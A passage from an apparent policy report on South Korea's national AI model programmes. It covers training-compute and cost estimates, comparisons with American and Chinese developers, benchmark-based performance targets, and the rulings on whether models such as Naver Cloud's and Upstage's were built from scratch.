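| 1,000 B200s | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3% |
| 10,000 Vera Rubins | 16-bit | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 27% |
| 10,000 Vera Rubins | 8-bit | 1.75 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 117% |
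| 10,000 Vera Rubins | 4-bit | 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 235% |

The 8-bit row is probably the most realistic for the new chips. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum discussion, describes 8-bit numbers as the likely standard for pretraining frontier models and uses the same formula to estimate about 10<sup>27</sup> operations for Claude Mythos. Bae's estimate of 10,000 Vera Rubin chips for a Mythos-class model therefore looks right, if one developer gets all of them for six months and the run succeeds.

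Running the chips for longer would help only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* suggests that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. A team that starts later can use better chips and methods, and may overtake one that started early and is still training.

### Comparison with American and Chinese developers

GPT-6 Astra is an uncertain guide to the compute needed. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so the largest training run may have used more than GPT-6 Astra's. But some very capable models used much less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later training. A reply to that post points out that Mythos and Fable could be exceptions,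 since Anthropic said only "most".

One Korean team's 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations are about a seventh of Anthropic's figure and more than three times the estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking. If a team with that much compute can't match Kimi K2 Thinking, its main problem is probably its data, its methods or how little it can experiment.

The difference in total resources is much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. At 8-bit precision, 10,000 Vera Rubins equal about 88,000 H100s, or 5% of OpenAI's total. That is also slightly less than the computing power of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger centre has 7% of the computing power of the largest American data centre, which would make it equal to about 105,000 H100s.

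Spending follows a similar pattern. The figures below for Anthropic come from Epoch AI. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) gives those for 2025, and Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) gives those for 2026.

| Programme or developer | Period | Spending on compute |
|---|---|---|
| One Foundation Model Project team | Six months of 2026 | $30 million (rental value) |
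| Frontier AI Project, public money for chips | 2027 | $2.9 billion |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $6.8 billion |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |
| OpenAI | 2026 | About $50 billion (commitment) |

The Frontier AI Project's entire 4.7 trillion won would cover about a month of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. Chinese companies are a more realistic comparison. Awesome Capital notes that MiniMax and Z.ai spend far less than Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

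The largest training runs will also have grown by the time a Korean model is ready. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest run will be about 10<sup>28</sup> operations by March 2028, eighteen months after GPT-6 Astra's release, and the Korean 8-bit run would be a tenth of its size. But the highest published estimate of training compute has less than doubled since Grok 4 in July 2025. At that pace, the Korean run would be about half the size of the largest. Until developers publish more figures, the fairest estimate is a tenth to a half.

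A one-off purchase can't hold even that position for long. If South Korea wanted its computing power to grow fivefold a year, and chips gave 49% more performance per won each year, it would have to buy about 10 trillion won of new chips in 2028 and 35 trillion won in 2029, even if it kept using every old one. The science ministry's entire proposed budget for 2027 is 29.6 trillion won. The government should treat the 3.9 trillion won as the price of one serious attempt, because staying level would cost several times more each year.

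### What the estimates leave out

The six-month totals assume that every chip is used for one successful run throughout the period. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says leading companies use much of their compute for experiments that test different training recipes. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas considers such tests essential before a long and costly run.

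If a team spends 35% of its 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on experiments, loses 10% to failed runs and needs 15% for later training, 40% is left for the final pretraining run. That is 5.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly more than the estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking. These shares are illustrative, but they show why a budget that looks large enough for one run can leave no room for a serious mistake. A company with a hundred times as many chips can try several designs and abandon the bad ones.

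The estimate also leaves out staff. Compute made up 57% to 70% of total spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, so staff and other costs added 43% to 75% to what they spent on compute. The 2027 budget includes 25 billion won for generative-AI talent, less than 1% of the amount for chips, so the companies in the programme will have to pay most of their researchers themselves.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI puts the yearly operating cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $0.9 billion, against $38 billion to build and equip it. If each Vera Rubin GPU needs 3 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 10,000 of them need 30 megawatts. Scaling Epoch AI's operating cost down to that size gives about $27 million a year, or 1% of the chip budget. Finding a site with a 30-megawatt connection could still delay the programme.

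Serving users can cost more than training. AI for All has 250 billion won in the 2027 budget, including rent for about 2,000 B200s. At the contest's rental price, those chips would cost 160 billion won a year, four times the support for one team. An official said this was enough for 10 million daily users.

That claim looks reasonable for an efficient chatbot. Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, so a model like Motif 3 needs 2.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per token. At 10% utilisation, 2,000 B200s could produce about 147,000 tokens per user per day if demand were spread evenly. With a model that uses ten times as many parameters per token, they could produce only about 15,000, which an AI agent can use on one programming task. A successful frontier model might therefore need more chips after its release than during training.

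### The case for waiting or following

A government might do better to let others pay to develop frontier models and copy them later. Roodman and Bye found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

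The price falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two years. If the labour ministry's benefits assistant costs a billion won a year to run, the same quality might cost 77 million won a year later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline, five- to tenfold a year, but at either rate waiting makes an existing capability much cheaper. As a reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out, some of the decline may come from investors subsidising users, and that part could reverse.

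These figures measure the cost of running a model, but a government deciding when to build needs the cost of training one, for which the evidence is weaker. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls about 60-fold a year. A critic in the discussion agreed that the usual estimate of threefold is too low but thought 60-fold too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks.

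Even under the low estimate, there is a strong case for waiting. If methods improve threefold in a year and chips give 49% more performance per won, a training run that costs 1 trillion won today will cost about 224 billion won a year from now, a saving of 776 billion. Waiting is the worse choice only if going without the model costs the country more than 65 billion won a month.

For the benefits assistant, it almost certainly doesn't. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a single consumer GPU trailed the frontier by a year or less, so the ministry would soon have a good free alternative.

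A follower lacks the newest capabilities when they matter most, and this objection to waiting is strongest for cyber defence. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. Once a capability is that cheap, attackers have it too. A defender that waits for the price to fall loses the months in which it could have found and fixed the flaws first.

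Falling prices also don't limit a country's total spending. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that newly possible tasks often require models to produce much longer outputs, and that every use adds to this cost. Following foreign developers also works only as long as they keep releasing models.

But the reply is a reason to build a domestic model only if that model is near the frontier. A Korean model that arrives a year late has the same weakness as a foreign one downloaded a year late, and it costs much more. Waiting to download foreign models is therefore the better choice for most public services.

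### Reliance on Nvidia, and what Korean chips can do

About 83% of the Frontier AI Project's public money would be spent on systems built around chips from one American company, Nvidia. The government plans to buy only Vera Rubin GPUs in 2027, according to *정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인* (최, 2026). The project is therefore most exposed between ordering the chips and receiving them.

If Washington blocked delivery, South Korea could still do a smaller training run on the chips it already has. It has 23,000 GPUs, 13,000 from the first purchase and 10,000 from 2026. If half were available for one run and averaged a B200's speed, they could perform about 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in six months using 8-bit numbers, about 30% of the operations in the planned run. The government should work out in advance which services would give up their chips. Buying some chips from AMD would protect it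 from an Nvidia shortage or price rise, but not from a US export block, because AMD is also American.

South Korea is strong in memory, which Epoch AI estimates accounts for 63% of AI chips' component costs. But the country's own AI processors are much less suited to replacing Nvidia's, because the best known were designed for inference, not training.

Training requires much more memory than inference. To run a 314-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, the chips have to hold 314 gigabytes of weights. During training they also store the corrections to each parameter and a running record of earlier corrections, which typically brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 5 terabytes. Training also needs fast links between chips, and software that can calculate the corrections and recover when a chip fails. Nvidia has spent many years developing both the links and the software.

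FuriosaAI's current chip, RNGD, is an inference accelerator with 48 gigabytes of memory. Seven could hold the weights of such a model, but training it would require 105 just to store the necessary data. RNGD's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about a ninth of a B200's, so matching one contest team's 1,000 GPUs would take roughly 9,000 RNGDs, even if the software and connections were good enough. FuriosaAI's Korean rival Rebellions also concentrates on inference. There is no public evidence that any leading Korean model was pretrained on Korean chips.

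In the August evaluation, experts praised Upstage for reducing reliance on foreign hardware by working with FuriosaAI. The praise is fair for running models, though FuriosaAI's RNGD chip still depends on a foreign manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC. Domestic inference chips can also help with training indirectly. If they took over AI for All's work, the 2,000 B200s it would otherwise rent would be free for training. In a year, those B200s could perform about 5.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations with 16-bit numbers, as much compute as four teams get in six months. In a chip blockade, this may be the most useful thing Korean chips could do. To find out whether they can do more, the government could pay a team to pretrain the same small model on Korean and Nvidia chips and publish the time, cost and number of failures for each.

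## Setting the performance target

A government that buys computing power for a national model also has to define how good the model must be. South Korea's Foundation Model Project began with a target of 95% of leading global models' performance. Officials can choose a test and a list of leading models to compare against, though both will change during the project. Even then, it is unclear whether dividing one model's score by another's measures anything about ability.

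### What a point on the index means

The South Korean debate mostly uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), a score from the private testing company Artificial Analysis. The company runs each model through the same tests, scales the results from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average. The version current in November 2026 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. In one test, a model works on multi-week business projects with thousands of files. In another, it changes the code of open-source programs, and a single serious fault reduces its score for the task to zero.

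The scores South Korea discussed in August come from version 4.1.1 of the index, which used the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer, counted for 16%. The index is a weighted average of percentage scores, so a model that improved only on Terminal-Bench would have to complete five or six more tasks (1 ÷ 0.16 = 6.25% of them) to gain one point.

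Large gains can come from a few tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026), Upstage's commercial model scored 42, about 27 points above its April predecessor. Its Terminal-Bench result rose from 12% to 57%, which accounts for about seven of the 27 points (a 45-point rise × a weight of 0.16).

The index summarises general ability in English well, but a Korean programme needs more. Artificial Analysis tests Korean and other languages separately, and those results don't count towards the index. AI models, mainly American ones, also mark some of the answers. When the company updated the marking models and one of its tests in August, most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A gap of one or two points may therefore mean very little.

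### South Korea's gap in August 2026

The gap between the best Korean entrant and the leaders was much larger than that. Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) compared it with three American models and reported that meeting the 95% target required a score above 57. The table shows the score needed to meet the target against each model and adds the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, whose score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE*.

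| Comparator | Score | 95% of that score | Motif 3's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 59.9 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 58.9 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 | 61 | 58.0 | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 57.0 | 78% |

The line of 57 is 95% of 60, Fable 5's score before the August update. It isn't 95% of any of the three American scores, so whoever calculated it may have used an old figure. Motif 3 was at least ten points short in any case. Kimi K3, with about 95% of the top score, had just reached the level South Korea originally asked for.

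The ministry then eliminated Motif, largely because of lower marks for usability, which left the project with weaker models. Edaily reports scores of 37 for Upstage's Solar Open 2, which is 59% of the top score, and 35 for SK Telecom's A.X K2. A later Edaily report gives 31 for LG AI Research's K-EXAONE 2.0.

Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the gap had narrowed since the first evaluation (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*), but the scores support this only for Motif. In January, LG's first K-EXAONE led the Korean models with 32 (The Korea Times, 2026), which was 64% of the world's top score of 50. Motif 3 improved on that share with 75%, while LG's share fell to 49%. Some of LG's fall may come from harder tests, because the first K-EXAONE scores only 22 on the August version, below K-EXAONE 2.0's score.

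The ministry also pointed out that Motif 3 was the best model from outside the United States and China. SemiAnalysis notes that it comfortably beat Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, both from American companies. But Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, as Willison (2026) reported the day before the ministry's announcement. Qwen has 27 billion parameters to Motif 3's 314 billion, so it needs less than a tenth of the memory. If the labour ministry only wanted a capable model to download for its benefits assistant, it would have had little reason to choose Motif 3, unless Motif 3 was better in Korean.

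### Why 75% of the score is not 75% of the ability

The ratio of two index scores depends on how hard the tests are. Suppose two models answer everything correctly on an easy test that counts for a fifth of an index. On the harder tests, the stronger model scores 54% and the weaker one 34%. Their totals are 63 and 47 (20 + 0.8 × 54 and 20 + 0.8 × 34), the same as the top score and Motif 3's in August. If the testing company drops the easy test, the totals become 54 and 34, and the weaker model's score falls from 75% to 63% of the stronger one's, although neither model has changed. Artificial Analysis dropped a test in June because it no longer separated the leading models.

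Part of the index also has an arbitrary zero. For the business projects, AI judges compare two models' work, and the company converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Ratings of 1,000 and 1,500 become 25% and 50%, which makes the weaker model look half as good. If the company instead divided the ratings by 2,500 without subtracting anything, they would become 40% and 60%, and the weaker model would look two-thirds as good. Neither ratio shows that the stronger model would win about 95% of comparisons under the usual Elo formula.

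In real work the difference can be greater still, because one mistake may spoil the result. A model that gets each step of a 20-step job right 99% of the time completes the whole job 82% of the time (0.99<sup>20</sup>). At 95% per step, it succeeds only 36% of the time. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, an attempt passes only if it meets a 95% threshold on the marking criteria. Claude Fable 5.1 passed on 9.6% of attempts, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 0.4%, and Kimi K3, also Chinese, on none. Yet according to Artificial Analysis, both Chinese models had 83% of Fable 5.1's score on the index in September. A tax authority would be badly mistaken to infer from that score that they were nearly as good at tax work.

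### How the line moves

A new foreign model can raise the 95% line immediately. Claude Opus 4.8 was the leading model until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. On that month's version of the index, Opus 4.8 scored 56 and Fable 5 scored 60, so the line rose from 53 to 57. Three days later the American order took Fable 5 offline, and Opus 4.8 was again the best available model. If the target covers only available models, the order lowered the line back to 53.

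The leading model will probably change during any six-month round. Epoch AI found that since GPT-4, no model has led Epoch's capability index for much more than three months. In July, four companies launched leading models within eight days (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026).

New index versions cause larger jumps. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that version 4.0 reduced the top score from 73 to 50 in January. The next table shows several models' scores under later versions. The autumn score for the first K-EXAONE is an estimate from Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE*, and the autumn score for Solar Pro 4 is from the German edition of Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4*. The autumn score for Motif 3 is less certain because it is from Opper's *Motif 3*, a company page that republishes Artificial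 Analysis data.

| Model | January, v4.0 | August, v4.1.1 | Autumn, v4.3 series | November, v5.0 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 50 | 63 | 53 (September) | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 60 | 44 | – |
| Motif 3 | – | 47 | 33.6 | – |
| Solar Pro 4 | – | 42 | 27 | 14 |
| K-EXAONE (first version) | 32 | 22 | 14 (estimate) | – |

A new version of the tests can change how two models compare even when neither model has changed. Solar Pro 4's score fell from 70% of Kimi K3's in August to 61% in the autumn. Motif 3 rose from 89% to 93% of the score of DeepSeek's August model, V4 Pro 0813, almost enough to meet a 95% target without any further work. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka therefore keeps results from different test versions separate in his catalogue of models (Raschka (2026)).

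On the v4.3 series, Motif 3 had at most 63% of the top score, since newer foreign models may have raised that score before the series ended. Results on the current series are less complete. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Upstage* gave Solar Pro 4 a score of 14 on version 5.0.2. Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had scored 36 earlier that month, so Solar Pro 4 had no more than 39% of the top score, down from 67% in August. Mistral Large 4, from France, scored 26. In August, Artificial Analysis had called South Korea a clear third behind the United States and China. Whether South Korea is still third depends on whether Motif 3 or a newer Korean model can beat Mistral Large 4.

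### Four ways to define "good enough"

A target set as a share of the top score is easy to explain to voters, but a team can raise its score without making a more useful model. It can tune the model to the tests or let it work much longer on each answer. Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4* puts the model's average time per index task at 65 minutes, against a median of under seven for models in a similar price range, which is longer than someone asking about unemployment benefit would wait. A government can also make its programme look better by choosing a convenient comparator or version. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, argues in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) that foreign indices should serve as a pass mark or carry limited weight. Otherwise, he says, South Korea will end up spending its budget to climb a foreign leaderboard.

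A target set as a lag in months is easier to maintain when tests change, because officials can run an old model on the new tests. In August, Motif 3 scored slightly higher than the original DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, had scored in June. CAISI matched that DeepSeek model to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Motif 3 was therefore about four months behind a leading Chinese developer and a year behind the American frontier, though this estimate is rough because it combines two different sets of tests. A government can also make the lag look shorter by choosing a favourable older model for the comparison. Officials should test hosted models while they are still available, because nobody can test them again once developers retire them.

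Fixed tasks are the best target for a service the state already understands, and the target would not change when a foreign developer released a new model. The labour ministry could require its benefits assistant to answer 95% of real enquiries correctly. On a test of 500 questions, it should set the pass mark at 484 rather than 475 (95% of 500), because a model with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would have less than a 5% chance of reaching 484. It could also fail any model that tells an eligible person not to apply, whatever its average score.

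Officials can make such a target too easy, and teams can train on leaked questions, so the ministry would need a hidden set of questions that it replaces regularly. The tasks also go out of date when benefit law changes. They go out of date faster in cyber defence, where a model that finds all of last year's flaws may miss the ones attackers are using now. The ministry should also give the tasks to the best free models, because if one of them passes, the domestic model needs some other justification.

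A target of parity with a named group of models gives a programme realistic competitors, but the result depends heavily on which models the group includes. Motif 3 was five points ahead of Inkling and 13 behind Kimi K3. The group can also improve quickly. On 16 June the best open-weight models on the index scored 44, so Motif 3's 47 would have beaten them all, but GLM-5.2 reached 51 within days and Kimi K3 entered at 57 on 16 July. If the group consists of open-weight models, their developers may also stop releasing weights, which would leave officials with no new ones to test.

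### South Korea's two new yardsticks

South Korea has changed its approach twice since the August results. On 27 August Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, said the third evaluation would use a "moving target". He said developers elsewhere had shifted towards agents, difficult reasoning and coding during the second round, so the ministry would set the new target with the teams. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon also doubted that a method designed a year and a half earlier still suited a field that changes every three to six months (서 (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*).

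The original target already moved with every foreign release, and now the ministry can also change what it tests. This is sensible because Artificial Analysis was also adding more agent tasks. But the teams are helping to write the criteria for their own evaluation, and the ministry has been slow to settle them. According to *독파모 3차 평가 '블라인드' 전환하나…인프라 확보 착수* (이, 2026), the ministry had still not announced the criteria on 24 November, and it expects to choose the two finalists in February. A team that learns the criteria after its main training run can do little more than adjust the finished model.

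The ministry could keep a moving target fair by publishing before each round the rule for setting it. For example, the target could be 95% of the median score of the five best models available to Korean users on a set date, using the version of the index in use that day. A median changes much less than a top score when one model appears or disappears. Reusing some tests from earlier rounds would let the public see whether the teams had improved.

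The other change concerns the Frontier AI Project. On 2 October Ryu called competing on equal terms with American companies an unrealistic aim. 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*, reports that he thought South Korea could come close to China's top open models with the planned public money and matching private investment. He added that such a model would solve a great many problems, and that the ministry was asking experts what level of performance would justify the expense.

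In August this target would have been no easier than the original one, because Kimi K3 was already at the 95% line. By September the best Chinese open models were at 44, while the 95% line was just over 50. The target is therefore now easier than the original, though a strong Chinese release could reverse that. Motif 3 had 76% of the Chinese models' score on the v4.3 series, so even the easier target is a long way off.

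Chinese open models are a sensible comparison because Korean companies and ministries could download them instead. But the goal fits poorly with one of Bae's main reasons for the project. He told the National Assembly in October that South Korea needed a frontier model partly to respond to cybersecurity threats (Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Attackers can download Chinese open models too, so a Korean model of the same quality would mainly be a backup in case those releases stop.

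Bae also said the existing Foundation Model Project should bring its models closer to widely used open-weight ones, so the two projects now have similar targets. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to say what the new project should achieve and how long it will take, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". A contract to match Kimi K3 by the end of 2027 would give the developer a clear goal, but free models may be much better by then. A contract to match the best Chinese open model on the delivery date would keep the goal relevant, but the developer could do all the work it planned and still miss it. The government could pay for a model that matches a named one by a set date and can perform a fixed set of security tasks, then compare it with the best free models before deciding whether ministries should use it.

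## Checking that a model is domestically built

South Korea's Foundation Model Project has an independence requirement as well as a performance target, because the quickest way to meet the target would be to download a strong Chinese model, train it a little more and rename it. The project notice specifies "a domestically developed model that carries out everything from model design to pre-training", as Digital Today reports, and excludes models made by fine-tuning a foreign one. The call also required models to be free of licensing problems with third parties, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*.

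In the first evaluation, in January 2026, the ministry applied technical, policy and ethical criteria. For the technical criterion, it checked whether the team had done all the training itself, with its own architecture, data and learning methods. A team may use open-source material, but it must at least initialise the weights, which means setting them to fresh, usually random, starting values, and train from there. For the policy criterion, the ministry checked whether South Korea could keep developing and running the model in any situation, without licence restrictions or outside interference. For the ethical criterion, it checked whether the team had complied with licences and disclosed what it had used.

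According to Digital Today, the ministry's rules for that round also excluded fine-tuned foreign models and external encoder weights used "frozen", meaning without further training. The rules required teams to do everything from design to pretraining from scratch.

### What a team may borrow

A team might take parts of a model from somebody else, such as the architecture, tokenizer or encoders. The architecture is the plan of the network, and the tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Encoders, which a model needs if it handles pictures or sound, are smaller networks that turn an image or a recording into numbers the language model can process. The table combines the ministry's statements with what it accepted in practice.

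| Component | May a team borrow it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | In practice yes, though the ministry wants original designs | Naver Cloud used the design of Alibaba's vision encoder, and the ministry objected only to the weights |
| Code | Yes, if the licence permits it and the team gives credit | Upstage reused open-source code for running its model |
| Tokenizer | Apparently yes | Naver Cloud adapted OpenAI's tiktoken |
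| Foreign encoder weights | Not unchanged; the stated minimum is to reset and retrain them | Naver Cloud's elimination |
| Foreign language-model weights | No | Any fine-tuned foreign model |
| The team's own earlier weights | In practice yes | Upstage's Solar Open 2 |
| Training data | Teams must secure and process their own, though the government buys some for them to share | Data bought for all the teams |
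| Other models' outputs | The listed criteria don't cover this | Naver Cloud used language models to write some of its training text |

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes carrying over 5.69 billion parameters from its predecessor, Solar Open 1, about 2% of the new model's 250 billion, and learning the rest through full pretraining. The rule about initialising weights would exclude this if read literally, which would make little sense because Upstage had trained the old weights itself. But reusing them means that anyone checking Solar Open 2 also has to trust the check on Solar Open 1.

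Foreign models can also influence training without contributing any weights. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) reports that the company fine-tuned a small Qwen model, made by China's Alibaba, to score the quality of Korean documents, and used the scores to filter its training data. A team could go further and distil a stronger model. Distillation can meet the technical minimum, because the weights can still start out random, but it might fail the licensing condition, given OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms.

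### Why Naver Cloud was eliminated

Naver Cloud presented two models in late December 2025, HyperCLOVA X SEED 8B Omni and the larger 32B Think (NAVER, 2025). It was the only one of the five teams whose entry could handle both pictures and sound. In early January, developers compared the 32B model's vision encoder with Alibaba's. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that the weights were 99.5% and 99.0% similar on two measures. Naver Cloud confirmed that it had used Alibaba's encoder.

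Naver argued that the language model was the "brain" and entirely its own work, while the vision encoder was an "optic nerve" that it could replace. It already had its own vision technology, VUClip, and had chosen a proven standard encoder to make the model more stable. Critics replied that an encoder also affects which visual details the model notices, so it does some of the brain's work. Industry sources told The Asia Business Daily that the encoder made up about 12% of the model's parameters. That seems high, because 12% of the model's 32 billion parameters would be 3.8 billion, six times the size of the encoder Naver later built to replace it.

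On 15 January the ministry eliminated two teams instead of the planned one. NC AI failed on its benchmark results. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but the ministry ruled that its model wasn't independent. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) includes a briefing transcript in which the ministry explained that Naver Cloud's technical report described using an open model's weights unchanged for the video and audio encoders. The ministry encouraged using open source, but not "free-riding on someone else's training experience".

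Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung acknowledged that the open-source material had no licensing problems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). The decision therefore depended on who had trained the weights. Naver Cloud later said that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed one played a small part, but the ministry disregarded this because the evaluation was already under way. Ryu added that, as far as he knew, the company had never asked in advance whether it could use the encoder.

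Ministry officials repeatedly described the encoder weights as frozen, but the company's documents suggest that they were right about the audio encoder and wrong about the vision encoders. The 32B Think report states that the vision encoder "remains unfrozen throughout training", and NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) says the same of the smaller model's vision encoder. It also says that a pretrained audio encoder stayed frozen, as did a borrowed component that turns images into tokens. Digital Today's *government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* gives a different reason for the elimination, that Naver Cloud had fine-tuned some outside weights.

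In January the ministry described the rule in two ways, and the difference matters for later rounds. If teams must start every component from random weights, both of Naver Cloud's vision encoders fail, however much further training they received. If the rule only forbids frozen weights, a team can download an encoder, train it briefly and pass.

The ruling was a reasonable reading of the notice, which required domestic design and pretraining. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University's AI research institute thought before the ruling that Naver Cloud's model was unlikely to qualify. Naver Cloud still had some reason to complain about the timing, because a week before the ruling a ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that there were no specific criteria for "from scratch" and no global standard. The ministry should have decided how to treat encoders before the teams began training.

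The ministry opened an extra call for applicants to fill the empty place. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao, which had lost in the original selection, declined to apply (The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026)). Motif Technologies joined in February.

### How to refine the rule

After the ruling, officials promised graded scores based on how much of the training a team had done itself, but the second round began without detailed criteria. Companies told Digital Today that they were combining several partners' technologies without knowing which might break the rules. In August the ministry said it had set the second-round criteria in consultation with the four teams and that none had disagreed, according to *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026).

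Academics disagreed about what the rule should protect. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University found the elimination predictable because the government wants these models for critical infrastructure. He suggested, however, defining independence as concretely as possible. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University told Digital Today that the government should reconsider making "from scratch" the core of the rule. He thinks the important thing is the country's right and ability to change and run the model independently.

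Graded scoring also needs a way to measure borrowing. The share of borrowed parameters is easy to calculate but can mislead, since an encoder with 2% of the parameters may provide all of a model's vision. Scoring each function separately, based on whether the team has trained a working component for it, would be more useful. A team that borrowed only its vision encoder would lose the marks for vision and keep those for language.

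### The accusation against Upstage

Upstage had faced a more serious accusation two weeks before the ruling. On 1 January Ko Seok-hyun, who heads the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open 100B was a modified copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Such copying would have broken the project's most basic rule. Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals passing through each layer of a network, and found a similarity of 96.8% in places, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

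The next day Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, to about 70 people from industry and government. Around 2,000 more watched online. Kim also said that the two models' tokenizers had only about 80,000 entries in common, or 41% of Solar Open's 196,000, whereas related tokenizers usually share over 70% (Digital Today). Upstage had reused some open-source code for running the model, which the licence allowed, and it corrected the wording of the credit.

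Ko deleted his report and made a narrower claim, that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without saying so (The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*). Kim answered that companies like Zhipu don't publish their training code, so outsiders could not have reused it. On 3 January Ko apologised for making the accusation public before checking it further. In the January evaluation, experts criticised both Upstage and SK Telecom for not properly crediting open-source models, but the ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming and let both teams advance.

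Kim's best evidence was the training record. One of his other arguments was weak. He noted that the LayerNorm weights were only 0.0004% of the model and concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. But comparing such a tiny part can't show whether the rest is the same or different.

### Why a similarity of 99% can mean nothing

Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It multiplies the lists together entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

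cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

LayerNorm weights typically start at 1 and stay positive, so any two sets point in roughly the same direction. Suppose two unrelated models have these four weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The products add up to 0.81 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 1.21 = 4.00. The squares of each model's weights add up to 4.04, so the cosine similarity is 4.00 / 4.04, or 0.99. Nearly all of this similarity comes from the shared average of 1, so it does not prove copying.

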